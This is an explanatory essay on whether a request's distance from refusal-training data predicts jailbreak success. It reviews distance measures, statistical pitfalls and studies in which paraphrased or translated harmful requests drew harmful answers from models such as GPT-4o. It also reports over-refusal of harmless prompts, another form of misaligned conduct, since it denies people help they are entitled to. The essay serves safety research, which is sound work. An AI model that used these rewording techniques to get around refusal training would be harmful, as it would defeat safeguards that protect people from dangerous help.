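# Whether distance from the training data predicts where refusal training fails

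## Refusal training and three ways to measure distance from it

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. It comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection. A pretrained model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a burglary. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a far smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. For refusal, those examples are harmful requests, each paired with a refusal or a safe answer.

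No refusal training set can contain every harmful request in every wording, language and format, so developers rely on the model to generalize to requests that weren't in its training data. It often does, but it would be useful to predict when it won't. The obvious guess is that failure becomes more likely as a request gets farther from the training examples. Whether that's true depends on what counts as a failure and how one measures distance.

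### The training objective

For example, refusal training might pair the request "How do I break into my neighbour's locked shed?" with the answer "I can't help with getting into someone else's property. If something of yours is in there, try asking your neighbour for it."

In supervised fine-tuning, the model is given a request and assigns a probability to each successive word, or piece of a word, of the refusal. The loss for that request and refusal, ℓ, is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. It is large when the model gives the refusal little probability and close to zero when the refusal is nearly certain. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce ℓ.

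A model that saw only such pairs could lower its loss by refusing everything, so developers usually mix in benign requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the whole objective as a weighted sum:

L = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(benign request, helpful answer)

The first sum runs over the harmful set and the second over the benign set. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α makes the model's refusals harder to bypass with prompts and usually makes the model less useful for everything else. The same two-part form, with only ℓ changed, covers reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a reward rule checks them for harm. Another method, preference learning, trains the model on a better and a worse answer to the same request and widens the gap between their probabilities.

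Both sums are finite, so the loss doesn't directly constrain the model's behaviour on requests outside the two sets. That behaviour depends on how the weight changes carry over. "Distance from the training data" can mean distance from the harmful set alone or from both sets together. The two distances can differ, since a burglary question phrased like a homework exercise might be far from the refusal examples but close to the helpful ones.

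### Refusing and doing no harm

An answer can be harmless without taking the form of a refusal, because harmlessness depends on what the answer would enable somebody to do. For example, a model can misread a harmful request or reply with general safety advice.

Safe answers that contain no explicit refusal are common enough to distort measurements. In a study of how further fine-tuning damages refusal, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests twice, once by searching for explicit refusals and once with a safety classifier. The two scores disagreed on 9,653 answers, about one in ten. In 92% of these disagreements, the search found no explicit refusal but the classifier rated the answer safe. Computing harmful compliance as one minus the refusal rate will therefore overstate it. Xue and colleagues do roughly this when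 they count an attack as successful if the answer lacks refusal keywords.

The inference in the other direction, that a refusal is harmless, is much safer. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) audits two datasets for training safety classifiers. In the first, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful"; in the second, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". These results depend partly on the rule for labelling a response as a refusal. A model can open with an apology and then help anyway. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts such an answer as compliance, because a refusal phrase does not cancel usable help elsewhere in the text. It also counts an effective redirection to something safe as a refusal, which other scorers would not.

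A general readiness to refuse does not protect a model either. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of harmful ones.

The two outcomes may even be separate inside the model. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at a later point. If so, a model might fail to refuse a distant request because it does not represent the request as harmful, or it might represent the harm and still not refuse. A distance measure that predicts one of these failures may not predict the other.

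OpenAI changed its training target partly for reasons of this kind. In Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the complaint against refusal training is that it judges the prompt. They gave OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model, two requests for the same technical information about pyrotechnics. It answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded suspicious. Their replacement, which went into GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the output. The reward for an answer is

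r = h · s

where s, from 0 to 1, scores compliance with the safety policy and h, also from 0 to 1, scores helpfulness. A seriously unsafe answer has s = 0 and earns nothing however helpful it is. A safe one can earn a high h either by doing what the user asked or by offering a decent alternative. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that points the user elsewhere.

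GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. But the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. In a controlled pair that differed only in safety training, safety improved on ambiguous requests and stayed about the same on malicious ones.

Refusal is still used as a measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the safe completion rate as its main metric for difficult everyday conversations, but still reports results on a fixed set of jailbreak tests (prompts that try to get around the training) as refusals of unsafe help. OpenAI also gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra on cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fall in refusals at greater distance could therefore mean either that safety is failing or just that the model has switched to a safe partial answer, and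 only a score for harm can distinguish the two.

### The hypothesis and where it came from

The hypothesis is that refusal training changes behaviour most on requests near its examples, so harmful compliance grows with distance from them. A plausible mechanism is that a weight update that makes the model more likely to refuse the shed request should also make it more likely to refuse requests it processes similarly, and should have less effect on requests it processes very differently.

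In this field, the idea dates to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since superseded, and proposed two explanations for why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, is that a prompt can set the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. The second, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining is far broader than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that the safety examples don't cover. When a request calls on one of those abilities, the model can follow it, but its refusal training does not carry over. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates this second explanation as overfitting, in which the model learns the particular patterns of limited safety data too closely.

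The 2023 account is narrower than the claim that refusal training fails more as requests get farther from the training data. It requires a request to be outside the safety data but still within the model's competence, because a model that cannot understand a harmful request will not give useful help with it. If the competing-objectives explanation is right, failures can also occur at any distance. Wei and colleagues did not measure distance. They had no access to the developers' safety data and had to judge what it probably left out.

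They also argued that scale would not close the gap and might widen it, since a larger model can process more kinds of input that its safety training has to cover. Developers now test for transfer. For example, half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. Such tests show whether robustness extends to unseen prompts, but not how far those prompts are from the training data.

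### Distances between words, embeddings and activations

The simplest family compares words. If A and B are the sets of distinct words in two texts, the Jaccard distance between them is

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

that is, one minus the number of shared words over the number of words found in either text. It ignores how often a word occurs. Jensen-Shannon divergence takes frequency into account. Let P and Q be the word distributions of the two texts, so that P(w) is the share of the first text made up of the word w, and let M be their average, ½(P + Q). Then

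JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / M(w))

With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for texts with no words in common. It works better for whole datasets than for single sentences, which have too few words to give a meaningful distribution.

Embedding distance tries to get at meaning. A text-embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training pushes texts of similar meaning towards similar directions. For vectors u and v the cosine distance is

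d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The embedding model is a separate system from the one under test, and nothing guarantees that the two agree about which requests are alike.

An older test is a reason not to assume that the newer measure predicts better. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 measures across 130 cases in which a small language model moved from one kind of text to another. Jensen-Shannon divergence correlated with the loss of performance at 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the task, while cosine distance correlated at only −0.01 to 0.22. This shows that a popular distance measure can be almost useless as a predictor, though the result does not carry over to refusal, because the tasks were ones like labelling parts of speech.

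Internal distance uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it reads a prompt. Measuring this distance requires choosing a layer, a position in the text and a version of the model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which studies how the effects of narrowly harmful fine-tuning spread, applies the cosine formula to activations from a middle layer at the last token of the prompt. It takes these activations from the model before fine-tuning, which is sensible because the fine-tuning then cannot have changed the distances used to predict its effects.

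Cosine distance treats every direction in the activations alike. Mahalanobis distance does not:

d(x) = √( (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) )

Here f(x) is the activation vector for prompt x, μ is the mean over the training examples, and Σ is now their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how those variations are correlated. Dividing by the covariance means that a deviation increases the distance more in directions where the training examples vary little. Suppose the examples vary independently along two directions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A prompt one unit from the mean is then at distance 0.5 if it deviates along the first direction and 2 if it deviates along the second.

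*Trust The Typical* (2026) reports that this allowance for covariance separates safe from toxic prompts far better. Predicting refusal is a different task, because a model may answer a prompt that is recognisably toxic. Some prompts are also unusual by any standard, so the relative version, which *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes, subtracts the distance to a broad background corpus, leaving the novelty relative to the training task.

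### Nearest example or average example

Because a training set has many points, the distance to it has to be summarised as one number. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest training example, or the average distance to the closest k. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) uses such an average on a model's internal states, and Xue and colleagues retrieve the 5 to 20 most similar training-derived examples for each test request. Centroid distance, which Li and colleagues use, is the distance to the average vector of the whole set.

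Nearest-neighbour distance and centroid distance can contradict each other. For example, a training set might contain two requests, one about burglary and one about tax fraud, whose vectors are at right angles and of equal length. Their average points midway, at 45 degrees to each. A test prompt in exactly the burglary direction has a nearest-neighbour distance of 0 and a centroid distance of 1 − cos 45°, or 0.29. A prompt that points midway has a nearest-neighbour distance of 0.29 and a centroid distance of 0, even though no training example resembles it. The wider the range of harms in the training set, the less its average represents any one of them.

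*AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a system for screening prompts, uses one compromise. It computes a prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the mean of its safe examples and to the mean of its unsafe ones, and keeps the smaller. This catches prompts unlike anything in the training data. But it would obscure distance from refusal training, because a harmful request close to the safe examples would get a low score even if it were far from the unsafe ones.

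### One request, three orderings

The table compares the training request about the shed with a paraphrase, a French translation and a harmless request that differs by one word. The word-based figures are calculated directly from these sentences. The ranks in the last two columns, where 1 is the nearest, are illustrative. They assume a multilingual embedding model and a layer of the tested model at which harmfulness strongly affects distance.

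| Test request | Jaccard distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Embedding rank | Internal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: "How do I break into my own locked shed?" | 0.20 | 0.11 | 2 | 3 |
| Paraphrase: "What's the best way to get into the locked shed next door without permission?" | 0.84 | 0.74 | 3 | 1 |
| Translation: "Comment entrer par effraction dans la remise verrouillée de mon voisin ?" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 2 |

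The harmless request is nearest by word overlap, with eight of ten words shared, while the translation shares none and is as far away as a text can be. Every other French sentence with no English words in it is equally far away, so word overlap can't rank them. A multilingual embedding model should place the translation nearest because it means the same thing, but an English-only model might well place it last.

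The internal column rests on the most assumptions, and some evidence supports them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, gave harmful prompts a harm score of 0.98 whether or not they contained alarming words. The probe gave harmless prompts with alarming words a score of 0.23. Lee and colleagues found much the same separation in three base models without safety training. Their probes ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 83% to 85% for a classifier that used only the words.

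But a probe finds the one direction that best separates harm from harmlessness, while cosine distance combines that direction with thousands of others, most of which represent other things, such as sheds, locks and the English language. The harmless request could easily still be the nearest. Mahalanobis distance is more likely to place it farther away, since refusal examples are all harmful and should vary little along the direction of harm.

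The model's behaviour need not follow any of these orderings. In the same probe experiment, the model refused 59% of the harmless prompts with alarming words, even though these had low harm scores, and 8% of ordinary harmless prompts. So the request about one's own shed may have a short word distance and be wrongly refused, while the translation may have a long one and get either a correct refusal or a harmful answer.

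## What it means for a distance to predict failure

For any measure of distance, "distance predicts failure" can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

### Four claims

1. Distance orders prompts within one shift type, meaning one way of differing from the training prompts, such as rewording or translation. Among paraphrases of refused requests, for example, the farther ones get harmful answers more often.
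2. Distance orders shift types. If translations lie farther from the training data than paraphrases do, translations also fail more often.
3. Distance forecasts a failure rate. Someone with a batch of new prompts at distance 0.4 can say in advance that about 15% of them will get harmful answers.
4. Distance causes failure. Adding training examples close to a prompt, and changing nothing else, makes the model more likely to refuse it.

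A tester with a limited budget only needs to rank prompts by risk and try the riskiest first, but a developer deciding whether to release a model in a new language needs a forecast of how often refusals will fail in that language.

The usual statistic is Spearman's rho, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well one quantity orders another. It uses only the order of the values, so it can support a claim about ordering but not a forecast. Failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3% at three increasing distances give a correlation of 1, and so do rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. A forecast requires a curve fitted on one set of prompts and checked on another. A causal claim requires an experiment on the training set, since a distant prompt may also be longer, vaguer or in a language that the model handles badly.

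One of these claims can hold when another doesn't. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, tested the common assumption that language models do better on text that resembles their pretraining data. When they kept the task fixed and translated it into other languages, a model pretrained mostly on English did best in English, and its performance tended to fall smoothly as they translated a larger share of each text. But across the different tasks of a standard benchmark, no measure of similarity correlated significantly with performance. (The strongest correlation, −0.67 between word-pair divergence and the scores of one instruction-tuned model, missed the strict significance threshold they used because they were testing many correlations.) Within a task, the examples that a model got right were not consistently closer to the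 pretraining data than the ones it got wrong.

One of their tests is close to the refusal question. They fine-tuned a model on a task and measured how similar each test example was to the nearest fine-tuning example. That similarity didn't correlate with performance either. I wouldn't put too much weight on this result for refusal, since the models had at most about 7 billion parameters and the test examples may all have been close to the training data.

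### The failure rate and the effect of training

Let h₀(x) be the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to request x before refusal training, and h₁(x) the probability afterwards. The failure rate on a set of requests is the average of h₁, and the effect of training is h₀ − h₁. The hypothesis that refusal training works best near its examples is about h₀ − h₁, but a jailbreak test of a finished model measures only h₁.

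The table gives invented figures for three groups of requests.

| Requests | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the training examples | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Far from them | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Far, in a format the model can barely read | 2% | 2% | 0 points |

In the first two rows, failure after training is four times as common far from the training data, but training lowered the failure rate by 50 percentage points in both. The rates differ because the distant requests failed more often before training. The third row has the lowest failure rate after training, although training didn't change it. So the failure rate after training can make distance look predictive when it isn't, and it can also hide a real limit on how far the effect of training extends.

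Whether the effect shrinks with distance also depends on the scale used to measure it. Training removed five-sixths of the harmful answers to the near requests but only five-ninths of those to the far ones, so the effect did shrink when measured as a proportion.

The remedy is an untrained-model control, which means running the same prompts through the model as it was before the training under study and computing the same correlation. Li and colleagues did this for harmful fine-tuning, where prompts closer to the training data should get worse answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 after fine-tuning and −0.07 before it, so the relationship wasn't just a property of the prompts. The control is useful because behaviour can carry over from the earlier model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports some signs that a model's alignment scores before and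 after such fine-tuning are positively correlated.

"Untrained" here means not trained on the examples in question. The model has still been pretrained, and pretrained models often refuse some harmful requests already. Some developers now aim for this. *Safety Pretraining* describes filtering and rewriting unsafe text in the pretraining data and adding synthetic refusals, which together cut the harmful compliance rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. If a model like that refuses a request far from its fine-tuning examples, the pretraining data may be the reason. A further control would be a copy fine-tuned for just as long on harmless data, since any fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses.

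### Where the distance starts

The best evidence comes from experiments that measure distance from known training examples. In *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, Wang (2026) fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on subsets of a collection of more than 80,000 examples. From that collection he picked 47 training prompts with many close neighbours and 2,999 evaluation prompts at varied distances, which he computed from the models' own vectors. The locations of the new training examples are therefore known. But all three were "Instruct" models, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions and, to varying degrees, to refuse. The 47 prompts are only the most recent part of what these models learned from, so distance from them is relevant to how fine-tuning changed the failure rate, not to the whole failure rate.

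Xue and colleagues knew the training examples and also started from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, so most of the refusals should have come from their own training. They removed the harmful wording from harmful training requests, leaving harmless fragments. The trained model refused many of these fragments, but it did so less often as they were reworded to be less like the original requests. Refusals therefore fell with distance from the training data, as expected, although this result concerns over-refusal and not harmful compliance.

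Researchers who study commercial models rarely have the training data, so some measure distance from a stand-in for it. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) start from a harmful "seed" question that the model refuses. They assume that the seed lies in the region covered by safety training, and they define a new prompt's closeness as its embedding distance from the seed. If the seed is a training example, the new prompt's nearest-neighbour distance is at most this distance, and could be far smaller because another training example may be closer. If the seed isn't a training example, its distance from the new prompt gives no such limit. The refusal doesn't show whether the seed was in the training data, since models also refuse requests they have never seen.

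Natural-sounding questions related to the seeds produced harmful compliance rates of 82% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-3.5, both old models now. This is good evidence that a model may comply with a request close in meaning to one it refuses. Because nobody outside OpenAI could measure how far these questions were from the training data, the result is weak evidence about the effect of that distance.

The weakest reference point is a whole group, such as "English text". Calling a French request distant from English safety data assumes that the safety data contains no French. Yauney and colleagues point out that even pretraining collections described as English contain some text in other languages. A comparison between groups also yields only one data point per group, however many prompts each contains, so it can support a claim about ranking types of shift but not about ranking individual prompts.

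### How pooling can reverse the answer

Suppose a team tests three sets of paraphrases and three sets of translations and gets these (invented) results.

| Shift type | Distance | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.1 | 10% |
| Paraphrase | 0.2 | 20% |
| Paraphrase | 0.3 | 30% |
| Translation | 0.6 | 2% |
| Translation | 0.7 | 4% |
| Translation | 0.8 | 6% |

The rank correlation between distance and failure is 1 within the paraphrases and 1 within the translations. Over all six rows together it is −0.54, and a straight line through them slopes downwards. A team that pooled its data would conclude that refusal training fails less often on distant requests, even though it fails more often on them within each shift type.

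A forecast based on the paraphrases would also be wrong. Their failure rate rises by 10 percentage points for every 0.1 of distance, and extending that line to 0.7 gives 70%, but the translations at 0.7 fail only 4% of the time. Adjusting for the two groups' different starting levels would still leave the wrong slope, because failure among the translations rises by only 2 points per 0.1.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) cites documented cases in demographics, economics and clinical research, and criticizes scientists for not routinely checking for it.

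Pooling can also create a correlation that is absent within each shift type. If all the paraphrases had failed at 5% and all the translations at 20%, distance would not predict failure within either type, yet the pooled rank correlation would be 0.88, because distance would indicate which prompts are translations. Papers that mix rewordings, languages and formats in one scatter plot should also report the correlation within each type.

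The same problem can arise when the prompts are more alike. Li and colleagues found their strong correlation across prompts on many subjects. When they compared paraphrases of one question, the correlations were between −0.23 and 0.07.

### Why averages correlate better than single prompts

Suppose distance determines a prompt's chance of failure exactly, and the chance rises in a straight line from 10% for the nearest prompts to 30% for the farthest. If each prompt is tried once, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between distance and outcome is still only about 0.14, because most of the variation in which prompts get a harmful answer is luck.

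Now sort the prompts by distance, divide them into bins of 20, and correlate the average distance in each bin with the bin's failure rate. The correlation rises to about 0.55. With bins of 100 it is about 0.82. Neither the model nor the prompts have changed. The approximate formula is

r ≈ √( V / (V + N/n) )

where V is the variance in failure that distance accounts for (0.0033 in this example), N is the variance left over in single outcomes (0.157) and n is the number of prompts per bin. Averaging divides the luck by n and leaves the trend almost untouched.

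Rusakov (2022) makes this point for neuroscience in *A misadventure of the correlation coefficient*, using 300 simulated data points scattered widely around a gentle slope. Averaging them into ten bins raised the correlation strongly but hardly changed the slope of the best-fitting line. He suggests relying on the slope where averaging suits the question. For refusal, the slope could be reported as, for example, a 20-percentage-point rise in harmful compliance from the nearest prompts to the farthest, which would stay about the same whatever the bin size.

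Binning is reasonable for forecasting the failure rate of a large batch, but quoting the binned correlation as though it applied to single prompts is a form of the ecological fallacy. *Investigating the ecological fallacy through sampling distributions constructed from finite populations* restates the rule that correlations between group averages are no guide to correlations between individual scores.

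Li and colleagues' correlation of −0.73 is of this kind, because they sorted 822 prompts into bins of at most 20 and used each bin's average score. Distance probably ranks individual prompts less well than that figure suggests. The contrast with the correlation of −0.07 before fine-tuning still holds, because they calculated both the same way.

### Evidence from other tasks

Researchers tested whether distance predicts failure on other tasks long before anyone studied refusal this way. The numbers from that work don't transfer to refusal, but the results show how much the answer depends on the task and the measure.

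In their 2020 survey, Kashyap and colleagues found that cosine distance correlated only weakly with the loss of performance, and not significantly on any of the three tasks. The best measure was different for each task. One of the more consistent measures, based on how easily a classifier could learn to tell the two kinds of text apart, correlated with the loss at 0.43 to 0.54. They also found that the datasets they had been treating as separate domains mostly didn't form separate clusters. The same could be true of shift types, since prompts that share a human label such as "role-play" needn't be close together in any of these spaces.

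Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, objected to the way people had been measuring the loss. Suppose a model scores 90 on the kind of text it trained on and 75 on a new kind. The drop of 15 looks like a failure to generalize. But if a model trained on the new kind of text scores only 80 there, then 10 of the 15 points reflect harder material and only 5 reflect the shift. In their terms,

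source drop = target drop + in-domain difference

with values here of 15, 5 and 10. They calculated all three over more than 14,000 domain shifts and compared them with Jensen-Shannon divergence. These are the average rank correlations for their fine-tuned models:

| Task | Divergence and source drop | Divergence and target drop | In-domain difference and source drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
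| Sentiment about specific features | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Question answering | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Question generation | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Summarization | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Title generation | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

Divergence was a fair predictor for the two sentiment tasks but close to useless for the source drop in the other five. The difficulty of the new material was usually a much stronger predictor, partly for the arithmetic reason that the in-domain difference is one of the two terms that add up to the source drop. Divergence predicted the target drop better, which is closer to what it should predict. For models given a few examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned, its correlations with both drops were between −0.08 and 0.26.

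Yauney and colleagues give an example in which difficulty varies but distance barely changes. They gave a model posts from two online forums, one on bicycles and one on computer science theory. The model could tell which forum a post came from, but it did no better than chance at telling whether a post was written before or after noon, even though the texts in the two tasks were almost equally similar to its pretraining data.

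This suggests a second control for refusal, besides the untrained model. If a model that learned to refuse in English fails on French requests, one could train another copy on French refusals. If that copy fails nearly as often, the French requests are hard to refuse for some reason other than their distance from English.

Most recently, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens trained models to tell vulnerable code snippets from their repaired versions (*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, 2026). They measured the distance from each test snippet to its nearest training snippet and sorted the test set by that distance into ten bins of 169 snippets. For their main model, CodeBERT, accuracy fell from 83.4% in the nearest bin to 47.9% in the farthest. Guessing would give about 50%.

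That is a drop of more than 35 points, but the rank correlation between distance and error for single snippets was only 0.157. In randomly chosen pairs of one wrongly and one correctly classified snippet, the wrongly classified one was farther away 59% of the time. The distance could therefore be useful for deciding which tenth of the code to send to a human reviewer, though it would give little information about any particular snippet.

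Distance was less reliable at ordering the shift types. Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, which the researchers had kept out of training, were on average the farthest from the training data, and the model classified 57.4% of those snippets correctly. Code from software projects it had never seen was closer, but the model classified only 51.7% of those snippets correctly. Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that high distance is necessary but not sufficient for severe failure. Their breakdown by type of bug makes me doubt that it is necessary. Accuracy was 54.2% on "use after free" bugs, where a program keeps using memory it has released, though their average distance was only moderate. Accuracy was 72.2% on out-of-bounds writes, at almost the same average distance.

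They suggest, plausibly, that the model raised false alarms on the unseen projects because repaired code from those projects tended to lie closer to the vulnerable training examples than to the repaired ones. Across all the repaired test code, the false alarm rate rose from 9.4% in the 10% of samples farthest from the vulnerable examples to 58.8% in the 10% closest to them. The false alarms depended on which kind of training example was nearby. Similarly, refusal training could fail on a harmful request because the request is close to the benign training examples, even if it is not very far from the training data as a whole.

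## Rewordings of refused requests: evidence from word and embedding distance

Rewording a refused request is about the smallest shift a tester can make, since the language, format and harm stay the same. In a 2024 study by Addepalli and colleagues, jailbreaks succeeded less often as the reworded requests got closer in embedding space to the originals. The study's way of counting successes would produce this pattern even if distance had no effect, so rewording no longer seems to offer the clearest evidence that distance matters.

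### A success rate that falls with similarity

Addepalli and colleagues used as seeds the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of harm. For each seed, they generated about 1,000 close paraphrases and about 1,000 looser rewordings, which approached the same subject from other angles and often added details. Both sets read like ordinary questions, without the role-play or strings of meaningless characters that many jailbreaks of the time used.

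An attack on a seed counted as successful if at least one rewording got a harmful answer, which in the main test meant a harmful answer in at least three of four tries. The looser rewordings reached the 82% success rate on GPT-4 mentioned earlier, while the close paraphrases reached 41%. Paraphrases succeeded on 80% of the malware seeds but only 10% of the physical harm seeds, though there were just ten seeds for each kind of harm.

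For GPT-3.5, the team also calculated the success rate at different levels of cosine similarity to the seed. The rate fell as similarity rose, but the looser rewordings still succeeded on close to 80% of seeds at a similarity of 0.7 (an embedding distance of 0.3).

All these distances are measured from the seed request, not from a known training example. Treating the seeds as training examples is doubtful for GPT-3.5, because it gave harmful answers to 29 of the 100 seeds without any rewording.

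### Fewer candidates, fewer successes

Suppose every rewording has the same 2% chance of getting a harmful answer, however close it is to the seed. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n rewordings succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

A stricter similarity limit that cut the number of candidate rewordings from 100 to 10 would lower the success rate from 87% to 18%, even though distance made no difference to any single prompt.

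The paper's text describes the similarity axis as a threshold, meaning each point on the graph includes every rewording at least that similar to the seed. On that reading, the curve could hardly have risen, because raising the threshold only removes rewordings and can't add a successful one. The caption could also mean that each point covers a separate band of similarity. The curve could then rise, but bands with fewer rewordings would still tend to have lower success rates. The graph is good evidence that some successful rewordings were fairly close to their seeds, but not that closer rewordings were less likely to succeed.

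Counting a seed as a success if even one of its 1,000 answers is judged harmful also magnifies scoring errors. The study's judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled 10.5% of safe answers as harmful when the team checked it against human labels. It probably makes far fewer mistakes on plain refusals, but even a rare mistake has many chances to occur in 1,000 answers. Repeating each question four times helps only partly, since the judge may make the same mistake each time.

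The measure is also easy to misread. About 90% of the seeds had at least one rewording that worked on GPT-4o, but the model gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of all the rewordings. The research organisation FAR.AI published a talk by Addepalli (2025), *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, with a written summary that incorrectly states that GPT-4o complied with over 90% of the reworded requests. In the talk, Addepalli concluded that safety training generalizes "partly, but not completely".

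### Failures per 1,000 rewordings

Average failure rates avoid the problem because they don't rise automatically with the number of candidates. The table gives the averages that Addepalli and colleagues report for six models, all now old, with randomness in their answers turned off.

| Model | Seeds that got a harmful answer | Harmful answers per 1,000 close paraphrases | Harmful answers per 1,000 looser rewordings |
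|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 22 | 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 25 | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 264 | 123 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11% | 182 | 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 357 | 95 |

The first three models refused every seed and failed more often on the looser rewordings. The other three, including GPT-3.5, failed two to four times as often on the close paraphrases as on the looser rewordings. GPT-3.5's average failure rate was therefore higher on the set closer to the seeds, but its similarity graph seems to show the opposite.

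The GPT-3.5 figures need some caution because a separate chart in the paper reverses the order in the table, giving 3.3 harmful answers per 100 looser rewordings and 1.6 per 100 paraphrases. A stricter rule for counting successes might explain why the chart's rates are so much lower, but it wouldn't obviously reverse the order, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Mixtral and Mistral follow the same order as GPT-3.5 in the table.

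Addepalli and colleagues suggest that the developers of the three newer models probably trained them on the seeds. If so, the training would protect better against close paraphrases than against looser rewordings. The older models probably hadn't seen many of the seeds, so they were likely to answer a close paraphrase for the same reason they answered the seed. On this account, distance from the seed is a reasonable stand-in for distance from the training data in the newer models but not in the older ones.

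This is plausible, but the only evidence that the newer models had seen the seeds is that they refused them. Models with better safety training of any kind would refuse them too.

The older models can also serve as a crude substitute for an untrained control model. When refusal is weak, the looser rewordings seem to draw fewer harmful answers than the close paraphrases, perhaps because many of them ask for something milder. GPT-4o gave 91% fewer harmful answers than GPT-3.5 to close paraphrases, but only 71% fewer to looser rewordings. Gemma 2 9B gave 96% and 80% fewer than Mistral 7B. Better safety training apparently removed a larger share of the harmful answers near the seeds than farther away, as the distance hypothesis predicts. The reduction in percentage points was also larger for the paraphrases. But these pairs of models differ in much more than their safety training, and two sets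 of rewordings give only two levels of distance.

Distance from the seed also leaves much of the variation in failures unexplained. GPT-4o's failures on looser rewordings averaged 36 per seed, with a standard deviation across seeds of 43. If every rewording had had the same chance of failure, the standard deviation would have been about 6. For the close paraphrases, the actual standard deviation was 60 and the expected one was 5. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the paraphrases of 33 seeds, but at least 100 to the paraphrases of each of six others. The seed a paraphrase came from would probably predict failure better than its distance from that seed.

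### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

The harmless fragments that Xue and colleagues tested give a measure of distance from known training requests. GPT-4o removed the harmful part of each request and then rewrote the remainder in three steps. The first rewrite kept every object and action and changed only the wording. The second could drop one object or action, and the third could drop any number of them. One training request about breaking into a filing cabinet became a request about opening one legally and, at the third step, a general question about obtaining documents safely from an office.

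The team tested these requests on two models. One was the "uncensored" Llama 3, which they trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The other was Llama 2, for which they placed a few agreeable words before each training refusal, so that the model would learn to refuse even after it had started to go along with a request. They also varied α, the weight on refusals, which was either 1 (no weight on benign examples) or 0.2. These are the percentages of harmless requests that each model refused:

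| Harmless request | Llama 3 before | Llama 3, α = 1 | Llama 3, α = 0.2 | Llama 2 before | Llama 2, α = 1 | Llama 2, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| First rewrite | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
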